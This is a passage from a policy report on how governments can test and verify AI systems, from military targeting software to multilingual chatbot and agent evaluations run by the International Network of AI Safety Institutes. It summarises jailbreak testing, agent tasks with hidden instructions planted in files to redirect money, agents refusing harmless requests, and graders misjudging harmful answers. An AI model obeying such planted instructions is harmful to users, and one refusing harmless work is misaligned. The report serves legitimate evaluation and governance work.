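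The error rate on civilian vehicles matters most because there are so many of them. Suppose a drone passes over 20,000 vehicles in a month, 20 of them the enemy's. If the software recognises 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the civilian ones, it will flag 18 enemy vehicles and about 100 civilian ones. An operator who trusts the alerts will be wrong about five times in six.

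The software may also do worse with some groups of people than others. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), from the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, treats this as a legal problem as well as a technical one, because biased software can make it harder for soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters and take proper precautions. A buyer should therefore test with local clothing, tools and customs, and give the results to its legal reviewers. Even a careful trial will miss something, and *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that systems can fail unpredictably when conditions in the field differ from their data.

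For decision-support software, the trial must include the officers who will use it. The army can give two groups of officers the same 50 past or invented cases, show the software's advice to only one group, and include ten cases in which the software wrongly recommends a strike. If officers with the software approve eight of the ten bad strikes and officers without it approve three, the software has made decisions worse in those cases, however accurate it is on average. The army should also give the officers as little time as they would have in combat, because checking advice takes time.

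#### Local data and updates

The vendor will often need local images to adapt its product. As in a detector trial, the army should keep its test recordings to itself, and it should consider what the images it does share reveal. Footage of its own bases could be valuable to the vendor's government or to anyone who steals it. Instead of sending images to the vendor, the army could train the product on its own machines with the vendor's engineers present.

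Each update may change which objects the software recognises. The Red Cross guide calls for a new legal review when a modification alters how a weapon works, and retraining a model can change a system's behaviour more than replacing its engine would. An army's contract therefore needs terms on notice of updates and on old versions, like those for the ministry's chatbot, and should also forbid automatic updates. Software that learns during operations is especially hard to review, because the version in use may differ from the tested one within a week.

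Soldiers can fairly object that an enemy may change its jamming or camouflage within weeks, so an army that spends four months testing each update will fight with outdated software. To reduce the delay, the army can run each new version overnight on a stored set of recordings. If the version passes, commanders can use it only for surveillance, or only where a person confirms every target from other evidence, until the army finishes a field trial. They should also make sure the system works without a connection to the vendor, since an order like the American one of June 2026 could come during a war.

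### What exporters keep secret and what buyers can ask for

Exporters have good reasons to protect military software. A buyer can often get useful evidence without the secret itself.

| Exporter's reason for secrecy | What the buyer can request |
|---|---|
| An enemy who knows how the system recognises targets can fool it | Error rates for each type of target, distance and weather, without the method |
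| A leak in one country would endanger every other user | Access for cleared staff on the vendor's premises, with no copies leaving the building |
| The training images came from secret satellites or allied forces | A list of the regions, seasons and sensors that the images cover |
| A rival could copy the product | Trials on the buyer's own recordings, which need no source code |
| The supplier state's law forbids release | Inspection by that state's officials, and a written list of the functions that the buyer will not control |

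Some of these requests also involve secrets. An enemy could use detailed error rates to learn which camouflage works, so the buyer has to protect them as carefully as the vendor does. A vendor may give a small state with weak security less than it asks for, and may be right to do so.

None of these reasons justifies forbidding the buyer to test whether the product works. The GT200's sellers told users not to open the device because this might damage its sensitive technology, but the Mexican physicists didn't need to open it to test it. If a vendor refuses even a blind trial on the buyer's own ground, the army should not let the system choose or recommend targets. The army could still use the software to sort drone footage for analysts who examine the images themselves, provided they also check a sample of what the software rejected.

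## Sharing verification among states

An army can run a blind trial on its own ground, but few states can test dozens of AI models in several languages after every update. Dias recommends that developing countries pool their resources. Under *pooled verification*, several states fund, govern and use the same testing or inspection.

### What the International Network has tested

The closest existing arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in late 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates the Network in 2026, and its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that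 the members have refocused on the science of evaluation. Governments with different policies can more easily stay in a body that only agrees on how to measure, but such a body also promises less, and the Network does not certify models.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published results from three joint testing exercises. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, a pilot in November 2024 led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They gave three standard tests to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. They also found that small differences in test setup could greatly change the result. Two institutes may therefore honestly report different results for the same model, so an official should compare their methods before suspecting either one.

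#### The multilingual test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking* (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). A third AI model graded the answers, and people at the national institutes then graded them again.

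Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but on privacy the highest-scoring other language beat English by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Results were worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably.

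The AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. The prompts also had problems. For example, Canadian staff pointed out that a prompt about infringing T. S. Eliot's copyright was not a request for anything illegal in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. The results come from one run per language and few graders, so small differences between languages mean little.

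#### The test of AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

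A large closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight one passed 23 per cent. These rates are far lower than those for chat, but not every failure was harmful. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless request, and some could not use their tools correctly. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. Two AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

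Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Australia drew on a national research agency, a university and several private groups, according to its Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A national institute can therefore take part without employing every specialist itself.

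Neither report would help a ministry much in choosing a product, because neither shows which model received which score. In Kiswahili, the two chat models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so the choice matters a great deal, but a Kenyan buyer cannot tell from the results which model to choose. The institutes wanted to improve testing methods, and anonymity probably made cooperation easier. A body that tests on behalf of relying states would have to name the products.

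#### What Kenya contributed

Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual test and wrote the analysis. They caught mistakes that an outsider would have missed. For example, the AI grader had not counted a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. They also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, which had about 80 fraud tasks in total.

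*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) infers each member's role from the published records. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and since Canada is wealthy, lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The records may omit some work, and they do not show whether either country chose its role.

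Kenya could probably repeat the multilingual test, because Singapore put the prompts and scoring into Moonshot, its free testing software, and both models were open-weight. Kenya has no documented right to rerun the agent test. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, including the scoring, and keep using the tools it helped build. These demands seem reasonable. Having participants lead part of the test would also improve the results, since Kenyan staff are more likely than Singaporean staff to notice when a grader misreads Kiswahili.

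### Regional efforts

In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. Singapore had already organized a regional test of AI models. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes how more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to make models produce stereotypes in regional languages and succeeded more than 1,000 times. The results are good evidence that the weakness exists, but they don't show how often ordinary users encounter it, because the participants were looking for failures.

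In Africa, researchers have gone further than governments. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, built AfroBench, which combines tests in 64 African languages, and led the work on IrokoBench, which covers 17. Adan and colleagues found that IrokoBench depended on five short-term sources of money, computing credits or model access, some of them from AI companies. Neither project documents computing power beyond its end date, so nobody has promised to run the tests on next year's models. The single African institute that Orembo prefers could start with these tests and mainly need to add permanent staff.

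### Five ways to share the work

Of the five designs below, governments already use only joint testing for AI. The rows for the other four describe how each would most plausibly work, based on proposals and on similar bodies in other fields.

| Design | Who pays | Who obtains access | Who sees the full results | Who decides | How someone could capture or block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by national institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | Mainly the institutes that lead | The participating institutes | Each government | The leads choose the questions; a vendor or supplier state withholds a model |
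| Regional laboratory | Member states and donors | The laboratory, by contract or through ordinary accounts | All members | Each government | The host or largest donor steers it; vendors ignore a small market |
| WHO-style prequalification body | Vendors' fees and donors | The body, as a condition of listing a product | The body, and national regulators that promise secrecy | The body lists; each government admits or buys | Donors choose which products matter; vendors do not apply |
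| Licensed private verifiers | Probably the vendors | The verifier, by contract with the vendor | The verifier and vendor, and the licensing government if it insists | The verifier certifies; the government sets the goals | Vendors choose lenient verifiers |
| International inspectorate | States, under a treaty | Inspectors, by legal right | The inspectorate, with findings for members | A board of member states | Supplier states stay out or obstruct inspections |

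Joint tests are the easiest to organise because the institutes already exist. But a country with no institute has nobody to send, and members can drop out of any exercise, as the United States did from the third. The Network would help states that rely on others' tests more if it let several of them send one shared team.

A regional laboratory would suit languages spoken in several countries. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could use the same Kiswahili tests, although their laws and health advice differ. The laboratory could test open-weight models and public chatbots without anyone's permission, but it would need more bargaining power than a few small markets have to get internal access. Members could limit the host country's influence by rotating the directorship and letting each state add its own questions.

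A prequalification body needs large buyers that require a listing, as WHO's programme for medicines has. AI has no such buyers yet, but development banks and UN agencies could refuse to fund a health chatbot that the body had not listed. Without such a requirement, a vendor would have little reason to pay a fee and risk rejection.

Fathom, an American non-profit, proposes **licensed private verifiers**, which it calls independent verification organisations. Shana Mansbach of Fathom described the plan at a February 2026 panel, which is summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). A government would define outcomes such as child safety or data privacy, and authorised private bodies would compete to test for them. If a company passed, judges would presume that it had taken proper care unless somebody proved otherwise. The company might also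 find insurance more easily and attract cautious customers.

Competition could produce better tests, as Mansbach hopes, but it could also produce easier ones if vendors choose who tests them. A common fund like Gujarat's, with the government assigning the verifier, would remove much of that danger. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese law professor on the same panel, doubted that executives would seek verification without a clear economic benefit and suggested that governments require it in their own purchases. A ministry could do this without a new court rule.

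Fathom wants verifiers' findings to be accepted across borders. Its *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) draws on more than 50 interviews in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. All are rich, so the study is weak evidence of how a country without testers could supervise a verifier. Such a country would probably have to rely on a licence issued to the verifier by a foreign government, and would need to know when that government had last withdrawn a verifier's licence.

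Only an international inspectorate would have a legal right to examine models that a company uses internally, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Two earlier attempts to give ordinary states their own means of observation help show what might be possible without that consent.

### The satellite agency and the test-ban sensors

In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missiles from space, and most other governments had to take their word for what the pictures showed. That May, France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the UN. A group of experts reported in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible. It would begin by analysing pictures from other countries' satellites, then add its own receiving stations, and eventually launch its own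 satellites.

Neither superpower supported the plan, since each had its own satellites and little reason to let other states judge its conduct. Their refusal was especially damaging because the plan's first stage depended on pictures from countries that already had satellites.

France launched a civilian satellite, SPOT 1, in 1986 and sold its pictures. In the early 1990s the Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened a satellite centre near Madrid that could analyse commercial pictures, and the EU later took it over. The centre was far less than Giscard had wanted, but it worked because a few states could start it with material that the superpowers did not control. For AI, open-weight models and public chatbots are comparable material.

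The organisation that monitors the 1996 nuclear test ban has its own sensors, with 337 stations and laboratories planned around the world and most already operating. They detect shaking in the ground and sound in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna sends the recordings and its analysis to member states, so a country with one seismologist can receive the same data as the United States. The organisation leaves its members to judge whether an explosion was a nuclear test. Members fund it according to their income.

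The sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, although the treaty has never come into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The organisation therefore cannot yet inspect suspicious sites under the treaty. Countries that host sensors can also interfere with them. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data.

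An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground abroad whether or not the country responsible agrees to monitoring. Outsiders can likewise learn something about a model from the answers it gives the public. Sixty states could send a model the same test questions every month, each in its own languages, and share all the answers. If a vendor gave one country a weaker filter, comparing the answers might expose it. But the states could not observe a model that the vendor uses only internally. They would need inspections for that, which the test-ban organisation also lacks.

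### What $30 million a year would buy

Suppose 60 states spend $30 million a year on a shared testing body, three times the budget of the American testing centre. An equal share would be $500,000 each a year. France could easily afford that, but Rwanda had raised only $1.2 million for its entire AI policy by 2023.

Members could instead pay according to their income. If 12 members are rich, 24 are middle-income and 24 are poor, the body could charge them $1.5 million, $375,000 and $125,000 each, respectively. The rich members would then pay $18 million of the $30 million budget. They would control the body if votes were proportional to payments, but equal votes might tempt them to leave, and losing four of them would cut the budget by a fifth. If payments were strictly proportional to national income, the body could come to depend on a single very large economy. The UN limits this problem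 in its regular budget by capping any member's share at 22 per cent.

The money could pay for the following:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 40 engineers and researchers at $250,000 each | $10.0 million |
| 60 language and subject specialists in member countries at $60,000 each | $3.6 million |
| 20 lawyers, security staff and administrators at $120,000 each | $2.4 million |
| Computing power and access to models | $5.0 million |
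| Eight outside audits at $500,000 each | $4.0 million |
| New test material | $2.0 million |
| Offices and secure systems | $2.0 million |
| A second team to repeat some of the tests | $1.0 million |

The salaries are guesses, and the largest AI companies pay their engineers much more. The audit price is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, their lowest level. A state acting alone could spend its $500,000 on one such audit or on two of the engineers, but not both.

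With this staff, the body could test ten models in 40 languages four times a year, using 700 prompts each time. Grading the 1.12 million answers by hand, at three minutes each, would take 56,000 hours, a little over half of the 60 specialists' working time. Querying the models would cost much less, about $154,000 even at the Project Glasswing price for Mythos Preview, if questions averaged 500 tokens and answers 1,000. Most of the money therefore has to go to staff. The computing budget is mainly for open-weight models and for agents, which need many steps to finish a task.

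A state can start with a small test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open-weight Llama model in six languages that took about two hours on one consumer computer. In English, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog together, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3 per cent. Software did the translation and grading, so native speakers should check both before anyone relies on the exact rate. The English result is also compatible with a true rate of up to 4 per cent. Even so, the test needs so little time and equipment that a university could repeat it whenever a new version appears.

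### Objections and replies

States that do not pay will still benefit. If the body publishes a warning about a chatbot, every health ministry can read it. This is good for patients, but it gives each government a reason to let the others pay. If 20 of the 60 states leave, an equal share rises to $750,000. The body could keep its warnings public but let only members choose which languages and products it tests first, see the full reports and send staff for training. The founding agreement could also take effect only once enough states have promised several years of funding.

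The rivalry between the United States and China may be harder to manage. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 countries that had signed a US statement on AI that they would lose their place in the American-led coalition if they joined China's competing framework. China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, objected to the declaration.

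A testing body can partly stay out of this contest by asking American and Chinese models the same questions and publishing both sets of results. It should cap both governments' contributions and not take on trade or supply policy. The test-ban organisation has kept the United States, China and Russia as members, although none of them is fully bound by the treaty. Washington or Beijing might still punish a small state for joining. If so, the state could let a university join instead, which would attract less attention but could not commit the government.

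Sharing test material among sixty governments also creates sixty places from which it can leak. A vendor can train its model to pass leaked test questions, and a criminal can use a leaked jailbreak. To reduce this risk, the body could have cleared staff from member states read the most dangerous material in one building, and send their governments the results for each version and language. If each state also kept a private set of questions, a leak from one state would compromise only that state's set. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods, but would withhold details that could help attackers or end up in training data.

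Vendors may refuse to give access. Even the EU needed five months to get Mythos for ENISA. A group of 60 smaller states can best put pressure on a vendor through purchasing. If the vendor makes $3 million a year in profit in each country, it can ignore any one of them, but losing all 60 would cost it $180 million a year. The states could all put the same test rights in their public contracts and refuse to negotiate separately. The vendor would try to break the agreement by offering one government a discount, so the members should publish their contract terms. None of this would help if an American export order blocked access.

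International bodies are also slow. The multilingual exercise produced a first summary (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) in February 2025 and its full evaluation report in June. By then Google had replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. Sixty governments would take longer still if they had to agree on every sentence. The test-ban organisation avoids much of this delay because it sends out data without asking members to agree on what the data mean. A testing body could work the same way, with members voting on the budget and priorities but not on the results. Staff would publish within a fixed time, say three weeks, and each government would decide what to do.

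States that all rely on one laboratory share its mistakes. This happened to the foreign authorities that accepted the 737 MAX certificate, and the Network's trouble with AI graders shows how it could happen with chatbots. Suppose the laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. Adding a second team with the same chance would reduce the risk that both miss it to 1 per cent, but only if their errors are independent. If both use the same prompts and the same grader, they will often miss the same things. The second team should therefore write its own questions and use its own graders, and the body should publish enough raw answers for universities to check. National staff should also continue their own small tests. The danger is greatest for states that close a competent national team to save money, since a state with no testers would probably have missed the fault anyway.

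### The Manchester Compact and the UN dialogue

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good.

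The third aim matters most to relying states, but the announcement does not say who would choose or pay the experts, or which governments would see their findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These standards may answer some of those questions.

The agreement may be difficult to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. This may help persuade other governments that Britain is not exporting its own rules, but it also means asking them to accept checks that Britain has not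 yet made compulsory at home. Most African countries would take part only through the African Union, which has one seat in the G20.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes many more states. It held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom. States can use it to compare rules and discuss the common testing framework that Guterres wants, but it has no laboratory and no power to demand access to a model. It could still be a good place for 20 or 30 relying states to agree on identical contract terms, since they would not need any supplier state's consent to do so.

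Burnham also offered to open the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The British government has not published the terms, so a ministry should test the offer with a narrow request. It could ask the institute to examine one version of one chatbot using questions from local nurses. The ministry's staff would run part of the test and keep the questions, the answers and the full report.
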